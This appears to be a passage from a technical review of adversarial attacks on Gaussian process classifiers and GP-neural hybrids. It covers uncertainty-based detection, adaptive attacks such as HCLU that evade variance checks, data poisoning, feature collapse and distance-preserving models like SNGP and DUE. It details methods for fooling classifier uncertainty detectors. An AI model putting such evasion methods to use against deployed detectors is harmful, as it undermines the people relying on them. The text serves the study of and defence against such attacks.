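The latent variable model gives more direct evidence about variance. On spam, its average variance rose from 0.0000023 to about 0.0001 under GPJM and the largest GPFGS step. On malware, it rose from 0.068 to as much as 0.28. On 3s and 8s, it hardly changed. On 1s and 9s, it mostly stayed at 0.0083 but fell to 0.0058 under the largest step built on the imitation network. The L2 attacks slightly lowered the variance on all three tasks where Grosse and colleagues tried them. The hypothesis therefore holds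 for large changes to spam and malware features, but not for the digits or for the attacks that worked best.

None of these attacks was adaptive, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers need further research. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), Grosse, Smith and colleagues later built an adaptive attack on GPCs and concluded that uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) also points out that adaptive attackers can generally get past detectors based on uncertainty.

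### The kernel's norm and the attack's norm

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attacks, the most effective in the experiment, were also among the hardest to detect. Grosse and colleagues suggested that this is related to the RBF kernel being a function of L2 distance. They proposed that a GPC may be especially vulnerable to attacks that use the dual of its kernel's norm.

The dual norm of a vector w is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 (the sum of absolute changes) and L∞ are duals of each other. If a linear classifier has weights w, an attacker who can make a change of size at most ε to the input can change the score by up to ε times the dual norm of w. Training that keeps this dual norm small therefore protects against the matching attack. The suggestion about kernels builds on *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu,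 Demontis and colleagues, 2016), which improved the security of linear classifiers by choosing the penalty on w to suit the attack. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) reports that, on spam and on handwritten 8s and 9s, penalising the L∞ norm of w made a linear support vector machine much more secure against L1 attacks. On the digits, the usual L2 penalty worked better against L2 attacks.

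For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient takes the place of w when the perturbation is small. Yadav and colleagues use this approximation to train kernel classifiers to resist attacks, adding a penalty of ε times the dual norm of the gradient. This dual norm is not directly related to the distance inside the kernel.

Russu recommends an RBF kernel against L2 attacks and a Laplacian kernel based on L1 distance against L1 attacks, the opposite of what the 2017 suggestion implies. The argument rests on an upper bound for how far an attack can lower the score, which is wrong in general. In the two-point model, the bound on the drop in the latent mean from x = 1 to x = −1 is 0.78, but the actual drop is 1.79. The derivation treats all the kernel weights as positive and applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it does not hold. Russu's kernel experiment does not settle the question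 either, because it tested only Laplacian kernels, and only against sparse attacks on PDF malware. Yadav and colleagues tested RBF and Laplacian kernels against both L2 and L∞ attacks, but both of their kernels use Euclidean distance.

There is a simpler reason why small L2 attacks are hard to detect with an RBF kernel. Before training, the difference between the latent values at two inputs a distance d apart has variance 2s²(1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²)), which is at most s²d²/ℓ². Training can only reduce it. The standard deviations of the two latent values cannot differ by more than the standard deviation of their difference, so

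|√v(x) − √v(x₀)| ≤ s · d/ℓ

An attack that moves an input by a tenth of a lengthscale can therefore raise the latent standard deviation by at most a tenth of its prior value. Minimising the L2 distance also minimises this limit, whether or not the attacker knows about the variance check. Attacks that minimise L0 or L∞ need not keep the limit small, since a small change to every pixel can add up to a large L2 distance.

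The limit explains why the variance stays low, but it does not make L2 attacks better at changing the class. The experiment also gives weaker evidence about other norms than Grosse and colleagues suggest. They state that attacks using other metrics clearly affected the uncertainty and that the rule rejected them throughout, but in their appendix it never rejected more than 11.2% of Carlini and Wagner's L0 and L∞ attacks, and the GPC still classified at least 94% of these inputs correctly. The experiment also cannot separate an effect of the kernel's norm from an effect of the dual norm, because L2 is its own dual. Separating them would require running L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on GPCs whose kernels use L1 distance.

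## Attacks that keep uncertainty low

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), Grosse and colleagues introduced an adaptive attack that requires low variance at the changed input. In January 2019, they withdrew their 2017 paper on the 95% rule, noting that its reasoning was incomplete and that a modified attack can break its thresholds.

### High confidence with low variance

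The new attack produces high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples. For an input x₀ that the GPC classifies correctly, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise |δ|₂

subject to: confidence in the wrong class at x₀ + δ > 0.95

and: v(x₀ + δ) ≤ v(x₀)

Grosse (2020), in *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?*, a doctoral thesis, adds that each feature must stay within its usual range.

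Grosse and colleagues solve the problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. It can keep each feature within fixed limits but accepts no other constraints, so the conditions on confidence and variance presumably entered the objective as penalties. The optimiser needs the gradient of the variance as well as that of the mean. For an RBF kernel, this gradient is

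∇v(x) = −(2/ℓ²) Σᵢ (S kₓ)ᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x)

This is the same kind of sum as the gradient of the latent mean, except that the weights change with x. Both gradients are smooth and exact, so a GPC is easy to attack with this kind of optimisation.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes the attack, with adjustable limits on confidence and variance. In the notebook *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, the attack is run on the half-moon data with a confidence limit of 0.75, and some inputs move away from all the data instead of reaching the other class. The optimiser follows the same gradients as PGD and can fail for the same reason.

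### Why a variance threshold cannot reject these examples

Suppose a defender rejects every input whose variance exceeds some threshold t. The HCLU example's variance is no higher than v(x₀), the variance of the original input, so any t that rejects the example also rejects the original. The attacker doesn't need to know t. Requiring a minimum confidence as well doesn't help unless the defender sets it above 0.95, which would reject many ordinary inputs.

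The argument holds for a single upper threshold for all inputs. The 95% rule also rejects unusually low variances, so an attacker would have to add a lower limit on the variance to the problem. A defender could also set a separate threshold for each predicted class. If inputs of class B usually have a much lower variance than those of class A, an altered A that the model labels B might have a variance that is normal for A but suspiciously high for B. An attacker who knows the threshold for B can use it in place of v(x₀), but would probably have to change the input more.

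### What low variance costs the attacker

In the two-point model, an attacker who starts at x = 1 can satisfy the variance condition by moving 2 units to the mirror-image point at −1. This example uses a confidence limit of 0.80 because the model never reaches 0.95. The table follows the move from 1 to −1.

| Change from x = 1 | Latent variance | Multiple of the original variance | Confidence in the wrong class |
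|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (boundary) | 0.40 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| 1.4 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 1.8 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

A change slightly above 1 flips the class, but the variance returns to its original level only after a change of 1.99, so an attacker must move the input about twice as far to pass the check. On an image, the extra distance could make the change visible to a person, even though the model's variance no longer reveals it. The check also protects against attackers with a limited budget. With a budget of 1.5, an attacker can change the class, but only with a variance of at least 0.25, which is 2.7 times the original.

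The distance an attacker must move an input depends on where it starts. An input at x₀ = 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, and so does its mirror image at −0.5, which is only 1 unit away. Inputs with unusually high variance that still pass the check are the easiest to attack unnoticed.

Most of the required change to the input comes from the confidence condition. An attacker who requires a confidence of 0.80 and ignores the variance must already move the input from 1 to −0.95, a change of 1.95. The variance condition adds only 0.04. The two conditions overlap because high confidence requires a large latent mean. By the probit formula with λ = 1, a confidence of 0.95 requires a latent mean of at least 1.64 in absolute value if the variance is zero, and 2.33 if the variance is 1. Under an RBF kernel, the latent mean is large only near training points, where the variance is also low.

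### Results on spam and images

Grosse and colleagues tested the attack on five two-class tasks: spam, 1s versus 9s, 3s versus 8s, and two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained each GPC on only 750 inputs. The attack fooled the GPC every time, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the limit, as expected if the optimiser used penalties. They also ran the attack without the variance condition. The table gives the average L2 change per feature for both versions, including two values that appear only in Grosse's thesis.

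| Task | High confidence only | High confidence and low variance |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 1s and 9s | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 3s and 8s | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Trousers and ankle boots | 0.194 | 0.194 |

Adding the variance condition made the attack little harder, as in the two-point model. It lowered the variance of the examples on every task except trousers and ankle boots, where the variance stayed within 1% of its original value. Grosse and colleagues infer that a GPC relies on slightly different features for confidence and for uncertainty.

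Grosse and colleagues do not define the size per feature exactly. If it is a root mean square, the total L2 change to a 784-pixel image is about 1.5 for 1s and 9s and about 5.4 for trousers and ankle boots. The second figure is large, as they also say. They report that almost all the altered images they display look like the originals, but they chose the examples with the smallest changes, so a typical altered image could be easier to spot.

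### Transfer to a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network places a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of networks sampled from that distribution. Its uncertainty is hard to optimise because it changes abruptly with the input, so Grosse and colleagues built HCLU examples on a GPC and tested them on the Bayesian network. The examples clearly lowered its accuracy on all five tasks, as well as the accuracy of an ordinary neural network and of a second GPC trained on different data.

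The Bayesian network was generally confident when it classified unmodified inputs correctly and uncertain when it misclassified them. But it misclassified many HCLU examples with high confidence and low variance, and was uncertain about some that it classified correctly. Grosse and colleagues show these results as histograms, without rates.

By contrast, examples from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, built on an ordinary neural network, fooled the Bayesian network less often and left the usual pattern intact. The comparison is not quite fair, because the attack used a margin of 0.7, which for two classes corresponds to 67% confidence on the network under attack. A confidence of 95% would need a margin of 2.94. The Carlini–Wagner examples therefore probably lay closer to the decision boundary, where most models are unsure, and a version with a larger margin might have transferred just as well.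 This weakens the case that an attacker needs a Bayesian substitute, but defenders would be worse off if any substitute worked.

In an earlier abstract, Grosse and colleagues present HCLU as an attack on GPs and conclude that both white-box and black-box attackers can circumvent the GPs' uncertainty estimates. In the later version, they treat the GPC mainly as a smooth stand-in for a Bayesian neural network, and conclude from the attack's transfer that the two models learn similar features. Grosse's thesis advises against using Bayesian uncertainty as a defence at all. In a 2022 NeurIPS workshop talk, *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse repeated that Bayesian uncertainty measures are easy to fool once the attacker adapts the optimisation.

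### Ten detectors and one partial success

HCLU followed a broader study of detectors for neural networks, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors they examined. For each detector, they minimised an objective that is low only when an input both fools the classifier and passes the detector's check.

One of the ten detectors measured uncertainty using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network so that repeated runs on the same input give varying outputs. The detector rejected inputs whose outputs varied too much. On MNIST, it caught 96% of signed-step and few-feature attacks while rejecting fewer than 1% of unmodified digits. When Carlini and Wagner's own attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught 75% of its examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

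Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The variance of the outputs ranged over several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight could balance it against the other terms of the objective. They then dropped the variance from the objective and searched for an input that many fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all assign to the same wrong class. The variance is low when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the failure of the first attack was not evidence that the detector was robust.

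The second attack needed an average L2 change of 3.68 on MNIST, up from 2.05 and close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 the average change grew fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break.

Another detector resembles a GPC's variance check more closely. It sums RBF kernels between an input's features in the network's last hidden layer and those of the training inputs in the predicted class, and it rejects the input if the sum is small. On CIFAR-10, 80% of ordinary adversarial examples had a higher sum than the originals, so the detector failed there even against attacks that ignored it. On MNIST, the adaptive attack raised the sum above the median for training inputs, but the average change to the input grew from 2.05 to 3.81. The attack estimated the sum from only 100 randomly chosen training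 inputs, so an attacker does not need the full training set.

On MNIST, both detectors thus forced the attacker to make changes about 1.8 times as large, close to the doubling in the two-point model. The theory does not determine this ratio, and the CIFAR-10 results show that it varies widely. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors against strong adaptive attacks, using data other than MNIST, and reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%.

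### Past the boundary, uncertainty falls again

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) observed the same rise and fall in variance in large neural networks as in the two-point model. When they pushed CIFAR-10 images towards a wrong class, the variance rose as the prediction flipped, then fell as the wrong class took over. An attack that stops at the first misclassification therefore stops near the point of greatest uncertainty, which makes detectors look better than they are.

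Ordinary attacks may keep uncertainty low even though they aren't designed to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three such attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 1/255. On most of 16 datasets, all three attacks lowered both accuracy and predictive entropy. These results are for entropy and provide little evidence about latent variance.

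Ledda and colleagues also attacked a network that uses an RBF kernel to measure uncertainty as the distance between an input's features and the nearest class centre. Moving the features towards another class's centre both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker needs no extra effort to pass an uncertainty check. The same would hold for a GPC whose classes form tight clusters.

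### Changing the uncertainty but not the label

An attacker can also make the uncertainty estimates useless without changing any predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, take one signed step that lowers the model's confidence if its prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step would change the predicted label, they halve it and try again, up to 15 times. A user who acts only on the most confident predictions then gets the ones most likely to be wrong, and checking overall accuracy doesn't reveal the attack because it stays the same.

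The attack was tested on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with steps of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one network, the changes were computed using other networks of the same design. The network's accuracy stayed at 76%, but its error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible rejection rates, rose from 7% to 44%. When the attack had full access to another network, almost all of that network's 20% most confident predictions became wrong. The attacker needs the true labels, or a good substitute for them, to know which way to push each input.

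The two studies reached conflicting results on ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, and larger ensembles more resilient still. Ledda and colleagues, whose attack only lowered uncertainty and took 150 small steps, found an ensemble of five networks the least robust of the methods they tested. The studies used different attacks and compared different models, so neither result gives a general ranking.

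Raising uncertainty is usually easier than lowering it. In the two-point model, moving an input from x = 1 to x = 1.5 triples its variance to 0.29 without changing the label, whereas an input at x = 4 must move 2.5 units to lower its variance to the same value. Arce and colleagues found this asymmetry in a small Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST. An L2 change of 0.5 sharply raised the entropy of digits. Lowering the entropy of pictures of letters, which the network had never seen, was harder, though a change of 0.5 still nearly erased the difference between digits and letters. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) likewise reports that lowering a classifier's confidence by 10% took fewer queries than raising it by 10%. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports the opposite for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, but attributes it partly to a poorly designed objective for lowering confidence.

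Training on adversarial examples does not reliably prevent these attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a network trained this way and found no significant protection. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that attacks aimed at entropy exposed poor calibration in a model that had held up better against standard attacks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adversarial training can improve accuracy under attack while making the model's uncertainty a worse guide to its errors, and proposes also penalising changes in uncertainty.

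### Tampering with the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can change the uncertainty without changing the input. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) delete some training cases and duplicate others. In a linear regression, their attack could raise or lower the uncertainty about a slope and was meant to keep the slope's estimate fixed. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) found the variance much harder to move than the mean when an attacker changes the weights of training cases, which stalled one version of its attack.

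In GP regression with fixed kernel settings, false labels leave the variance unchanged, but deleting or duplicating inputs changes it. In the two-point model, removing the training point at −1 raises the variance there from 0.09 to 0.98. Adding a training point in an empty region lowers the variance around it, whatever the point's label. An attacker who can insert a few training inputs could therefore lower the variance in a chosen region so that later adversarial examples there pass the check.

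## Gaussian processes on top of neural networks

The GPCs that Grosse and colleagues attacked compared raw features such as pixels and separated only two classes. Larger image tasks are hard for such models. Inducing points largely solve the computational problem of training, but pixel distance remains a poor guide to what an image shows. For example, if a white vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background shifts sideways by one pixel, 40 pixels change, an L2 distance of 6.3. Erasing the stroke changes only 20 pixels, a distance of 4.5. An RBF kernel on pixels therefore gives the original a higher similarity to a blank image than to the shifted stroke.

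Neural networks learn features that cope with such shifts. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) combined neural networks with Gaussian processes in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* and reported that the hybrid was much more robust to adversarial examples than an ordinary network.

### How a hybrid model works

Their main model for MNIST classifies an image in three steps:

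1. A convolutional network turns the image into 100 features.
2. A GP with an RBF kernel takes these features as its input. It has one latent function for each of the ten digits and 100 inducing points, which lie in the space of features.
3. A link function called the robust-max gives a probability of 0.999 to the class with the largest latent value and divides the remaining 0.001 among the other nine.

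The latent values are uncertain, so the model averages the robust-max over their Gaussian distributions. The probability of a class is then almost exactly the probability that its latent value is the largest of the ten. Far from all the inducing points, each latent function returns to its prior. Every class is then equally likely to have the largest value, so each gets a probability of one tenth.

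Training adjusts the network's weights, the kernel settings and the inducing points together. Since the exact marginal likelihood is intractable, Bradshaw and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(Y) ≥ Σ E_q[log p(y | f(x))] − KL(q(f_Z) ‖ p(f_Z))

q is a Gaussian distribution over the latent values f_Z at the inducing points Z. The sum over the training images rewards high probabilities for the correct labels. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the GP prior, and it penalises latent values that the prior makes unlikely. The bound is differentiable, so its gradient also trains the network below the GP. With a 40-layer network for CIFAR-10, this joint training failed from random starting weights, so Bradshaw and colleagues first trained the network with an ordinary output layer and then replaced that layer with a GP.

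On MNIST, the hybrid classified 99.3% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers.

### Single-step attacks on handwritten digits

As the FGSM step size grew, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's. Bradshaw and colleagues suspected that the attack itself partly explained the difference. They point out that with an RBF kernel, the step does not necessarily move the input towards another class, as happened with the attacker who started at x = 1.5 in the two-point model.

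They therefore also tested the hybrid on adversarial examples built against the ordinary network. The hybrid again made fewer errors than that network, but more than it had made on examples built from its own gradient. An attacker who has the whole model should do at least as well as one who has only a substitute, so the direct attack had overstated the hybrid's robustness. On the transferred examples, using a deeper ordinary network reduced errors about as much as adding the Gaussian process.

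As the transferred steps grew, the hybrid's predictive entropy rose towards 3.32 bits, the entropy of a uniform distribution over ten classes. Anyone using an uncertainty check would want this behaviour. But FGSM is not designed to limit the entropy or produce a confident mistake, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who tries to do either.

### The L2 attack and its failures

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack normally uses a network's logits, the scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. It minimises the squared size of the change to the input plus a multiple of the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, to find the point where this gap just becomes negative. The hybrid has no logits, only a distribution for each latent value. Under softmax, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so Bradshaw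 and colleagues computed this logarithm from the robust-max probabilities and used it in place of the logit gap.

On 1,000 MNIST test images, the attack always succeeded against the ordinary networks but failed to find an adversarial example against the hybrid for 381 images. Where it succeeded on the hybrid, the change was on average 0.529 larger in L2 distance than for the ordinary network. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this equals 0.26 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

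In each of the 381 failures, an adversarial example exists but the search did not find it. The attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so any image of a different digit that the hybrid classifies correctly would count as a success.

The robust-max is probably the reason. It gives every wrong class a probability of at least 0.00011, so the logarithm used in place of the logit gap can never exceed 9.1. When the correct class's latent value leads by six standard deviations, the chance that a given rival has the larger value is about one in a billion, and the substitute gap is within 0.00001 of its ceiling. Small changes to the image then barely affect the gap, so the optimiser has almost no gradient to follow. An ordinary network's logit gap has no ceiling, and neither do the hybrid's latent means, so an attack on those means would show how many of the 381 images are really hard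 to attack. Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings and warned that tuning might make it more effective.

The average difference of 0.529 is better evidence, though it covers only the 619 images on which the search succeeded. The examples it found lie close to the decision boundary. The hybrid's average log likelihood on them (the natural log of the probability it gave the correct class) was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44, so the hybrid was generally unsure when it misclassified them. Like examples from other attacks that stop at the boundary, they rarely transferred between models. The hybrid misclassified 0.9% of the examples built on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 3.1% of those built on the hybrid.

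### Colour photographs

The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the hybrid and the ordinary network were both about 77% accurate. Changing each colour value by roughly one brightness level was enough to cause errors on many images, and Bradshaw and colleagues call both models very fragile. FGSM also worked better against the hybrid than it had on MNIST. They suggest that the features of different classes no longer form separate clusters, so a step away from one class is more likely to end in another.

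The L2 attack failed on 207 of 1,000 images against the hybrid. When it succeeded, it needed changes that were 0.071 larger on average than against the ordinary network, with pixels between 0 and 1. That difference is equivalent to changing about 109 of the 1,024 pixels by one brightness level. For one picture of a deer, the attack needed a distance of 0.04 on the ordinary network and 0.08 on the hybrid, and a person would struggle to notice either change.

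### Digits from other sources

Bradshaw and colleagues also tested how models trained on MNIST handle digits from three other datasets. ANOMNIST contains 900 digits drawn by one of the researchers. Semeion contains 1,593 digits from 80 writers, and SVHN contains 26,032 photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy, followed by average log likelihood, which is −2.30 for a model that always gives each digit a probability of one tenth.

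| Test data | Small network | Small hybrid | Deeper network | Deeper hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0%, −0.04 | 99.3%, −0.04 | 99.6%, −0.02 | 99.4%, −0.04 |
| ANOMNIST | 78.1%, −1.13 | 83.1%, −0.82 | 88.9%, −0.46 | 86.7%, −0.86 |
| Semeion | 24.9%, −9.61 | 32.0%, −2.84 | 45.0%, −4.84 | 31.7%, −3.46 |
| SVHN | 30.4%, −4.69 | 27.6%, −2.15 | 37.1%, −2.84 | 23.2%, −2.60 |

On Semeion and SVHN, the hybrids had better log likelihoods than the ordinary networks, although the deeper network was more accurate. The hybrids made fewer confident mistakes, but on Semeion both still did worse than uniform guessing.

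The robust-max accounts for part of the improvement. It gives each class a probability of at least 0.00011, so a hybrid cannot score below −9.1 on any image, while the small network averaged −9.61 on Semeion. Giving the ordinary networks the same minimum would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the GP.

### Distance between features

The limit on how much a small change can raise a GPC's latent standard deviation also holds in a hybrid, but it depends on the distance between feature vectors instead of images. It gives no protection if a small change to the image moves the features a long way. Suppose the two-point model receives its input from a network that multiplies a raw input u by 10, so that x = 1 corresponds to u = 0.1. An attacker who wants a confident mistake with low variance still has to move x from 1 to −1, but now needs to change u by only 0.2 instead of 2.

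Ordinary adversarial examples move a network's features in this way, and training a GP on top does not by itself stop them. Other classifiers that compare learned features have the same weakness. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) examines a defence that classifies an image by its nearest neighbours among the training images in a network's feature space. A gradient attack designed for this defence found adversarial examples on MNIST.

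### Feature collapse

A network can also give very different images nearly the same features. An unfamiliar image may then have features close to those of the training data, where the GP's variance is low. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem, called feature collapse, and shows that the training objective encourages it.

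Their argument uses the marginal likelihood of GP regression, which combines a fit term with a penalty on model complexity. Once the model fits the data well, the fit term stays roughly constant, and training can improve the objective only by lowering the penalty, log |K + σ²I|. The penalty falls as the features of training points move closer together. For two training points with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, it is 0.19 if their features are far apart and −1.56 if they coincide. Nothing in the objective prevents unfamiliar inputs from being mapped close to the training data, although the labels do keep different classes apart.

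In a two-dimensional example, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane almost onto a line and moved a point from an empty region onto one of the classes. A model similar to that of Bradshaw and colleagues was also confident far from the data on the half-moon task. Using an RBF kernel in a hybrid therefore does not automatically make it uncertain far from the data.

van Amersfoort and colleagues then trained hybrids on CIFAR-10 and measured how well predictive entropy separated its test images from house numbers. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random house number gets a higher entropy than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The hybrid design of Bradshaw and colleagues scored 0.876 without a constraint on the features and 0.958 with one. A related hybrid went from 0.498 to 0.959.

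The two versions of each hybrid also used different networks, a wide residual network for the constrained version and an older design without residual connections for the unconstrained one. A wide residual network with no GP scored 0.932, so the better architecture may explain much of the rise from 0.876.

### Designs that preserve distance

To prevent collapse, later hybrids constrain the network so that distances between features roughly match distances between inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, state the requirement as a bi-Lipschitz condition. For some positive constants L₁ and L₂, every pair of inputs must satisfy

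L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where h(x) is the feature vector of input x and d is a suitable distance between inputs. The lower limit prevents feature collapse. The upper limit matters for adversarial examples, because it restricts how far a small change to the input can move the features.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses residual blocks, which add a learned correction g(x) to their input x. If the correction changes by at most α times the change in x, with α below 1, a block multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. SNGP controls α with spectral normalization, which rescales each weight matrix to limit how much it can stretch any vector. The output layer is an approximate GP built from random cosine functions of the features.

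The limits multiply across blocks. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, the network could shrink a distance to 1/4,096 of its size or stretch it 130-fold. With α = 0.95, it could stretch distances about 3,000-fold. A trained network will usually stay far inside these worst-case limits, but an attacker looks for the inputs where it distorts distances most.

Practical settings are often looser still. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), the model of van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses a spectral normalization limit of 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, uses 6 for SNGP. The argument no longer guarantees the lower limit at such values. If α were 3 for each of 12 blocks, the upper limit would allow a stretch by a factor of 17 million.

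Other parts of a network weaken the guarantee further. Layers that reduce an image's resolution discard information, so they cannot satisfy the lower limit. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation of distance impossible and probably undesirable, because a very tight limit pushes each block towards copying its input and makes the network less accurate. Self-attention layers in transformers have no upper limit, which *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) gives as the reason SNGP fails on transformers.

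SNGP and DUE also differ in how their variance changes as training data are added. SNGP uses a fixed number of random functions, so its variance shrinks everywhere, even in regions that contain no data. In a one-dimensional example, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP's error bars in an empty region were wide after training on 1,000 points but very narrow after a million. DUE uses inducing points, and its error bars stayed wide. On the CIFAR-10 and house-number test, DUE scored 0.958, SNGP 0.940 and an ensemble of five ordinary networks 0.967.

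### Unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks

These scores measure how well a model recognises images of a different kind that were not chosen to fool it. More recent evidence for SNGP is of the same type. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest single-model methods, based on its calibration and detection of unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained it on images of white blood cells and amyloid plaques and found higher entropy on images from other datasets.

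An attacker can instead aim for the part of feature space occupied by another class's training images, where a distance-aware model should be confident. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* makes the related criticism that distance-based methods do not train the uncertainty to remain reliable under attack. For example, Ledda and colleagues attacked a network with RBF class centres and lowered its uncertainty while changing the label. That network resembles DUQ, a forerunner of DUE that uses class centres instead of a GP and normally includes a penalty to preserve distances.

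SNGP and DUE could make such attacks harder if their upper limits were tight. But a classifier must separate similar-looking images from different classes, so its features have to change quickly near those images. Tests on unfamiliar data do not measure this conflict. An informative test would run the HCLU attack on these models, with gradients taken through both the GP and the network.

### Noise, blur and a GP layer

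Javed, Mihaylova and Bouaynaya (2022), in *Robustness analysis of Gaussian process convolutional neural network with uncertainty quantification*, report that their hybrid, a GP on top of two convolutional layers, is robust to noise, blur and adversarial attacks. After each ordinary training update, a second update replaces the images with similar ones and adds a loss that penalises differences between the predictions and the labels. The table compares training without this loss to training with a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

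| Dataset | Extra loss | Unmodified | Random noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| MNIST | Yes | 97% | 89% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 85% | 32% | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 88% | 53% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 67% | 10% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 73% | 26% | 38% |

Both versions have a GP layer, so the improvement comes from the training method. Without the extra loss, the hybrid's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. A GP on top of a network evidently does not make it robust even to random noise.

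There is less evidence on adversarial attacks. Javed and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST using the gradient of the convolutional network's output, without the GP, and plotted the variance of the predicted probabilities against the step size. They did not report accuracy under the attack. The variance changed under the attack, and they suggest using it as an early warning, but say it stops being useful once the attack exceeds a certain strength. Their hybrid took 1.18 minutes, compared with 7.27 for a dropout network that made 100 passes per image.

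### A GP that replaces the network

The GP that Waegemans attacked has no learned features, so training cannot cause feature collapse. As a convolutional network with random weights gains channels, its outputs approach a GP whose kernel depends only on the architecture and the variances of the weights. Waegemans used this kernel for a network with seven convolutional layers, treated the labels as measurements, and computed each class's probability from the latent mean and variance. For comparison, he trained ordinary networks with the same layers and 16 to 128 channels.

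With all ten digits and 1,000 training images of each, the GP and the best of these networks had almost the same accuracy on unmodified images, about 98%. Under FGSM with a step of 0.1, the GP stayed above 80% while every other model fell below 60%. The gap narrowed when the networks trained on all 60,000 images, which was impractical for the GP. The networks with 16 and 64 channels then did better than the GP for steps above 0.2.

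The results for 3s and 8s were less favourable to the GP. At a step of 0.1, both the GP and the 32-channel network stayed above 90% accuracy, while the networks with 16 and 64 channels scored 81.2% and 54.0%. At 0.4, the GP classified only one of 1,984 images correctly, compared with 747 for the 16-channel network and 509 for the 32-channel network.

Waegemans traced this apparent robustness to vanishing gradients. For 714 images on the 16-channel network and 417 on the 32-channel one, the computed gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM did not change the image. These networks were so confident that the sigmoid function, which turns their output into a probability, had become numerically flat. Only one image had a zero gradient on the GP. Vanishing gradients therefore made the ordinary networks look more robust than they were, whereas in the experiments of Bradshaw and colleagues they may have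 had this effect on the hybrid. Attacking the output before the sigmoid would have avoided the problem.

The GP was also slow, because it must compare each new image with every training image. It took about 50 times as long per image as the 128-channel network and almost 1,000 times as long as the 16-channel one.

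## Bounding the latent mean and variance over a region

To rule out adversarial examples in a perturbation region T, a defender needs bounds on the prediction that hold at every point of T, including those no attack has tried. Blaas, Patanè and colleagues developed a method for computing such bounds in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2020). Patanè and colleagues extended it to regression and worked out the formulas for many kernels.

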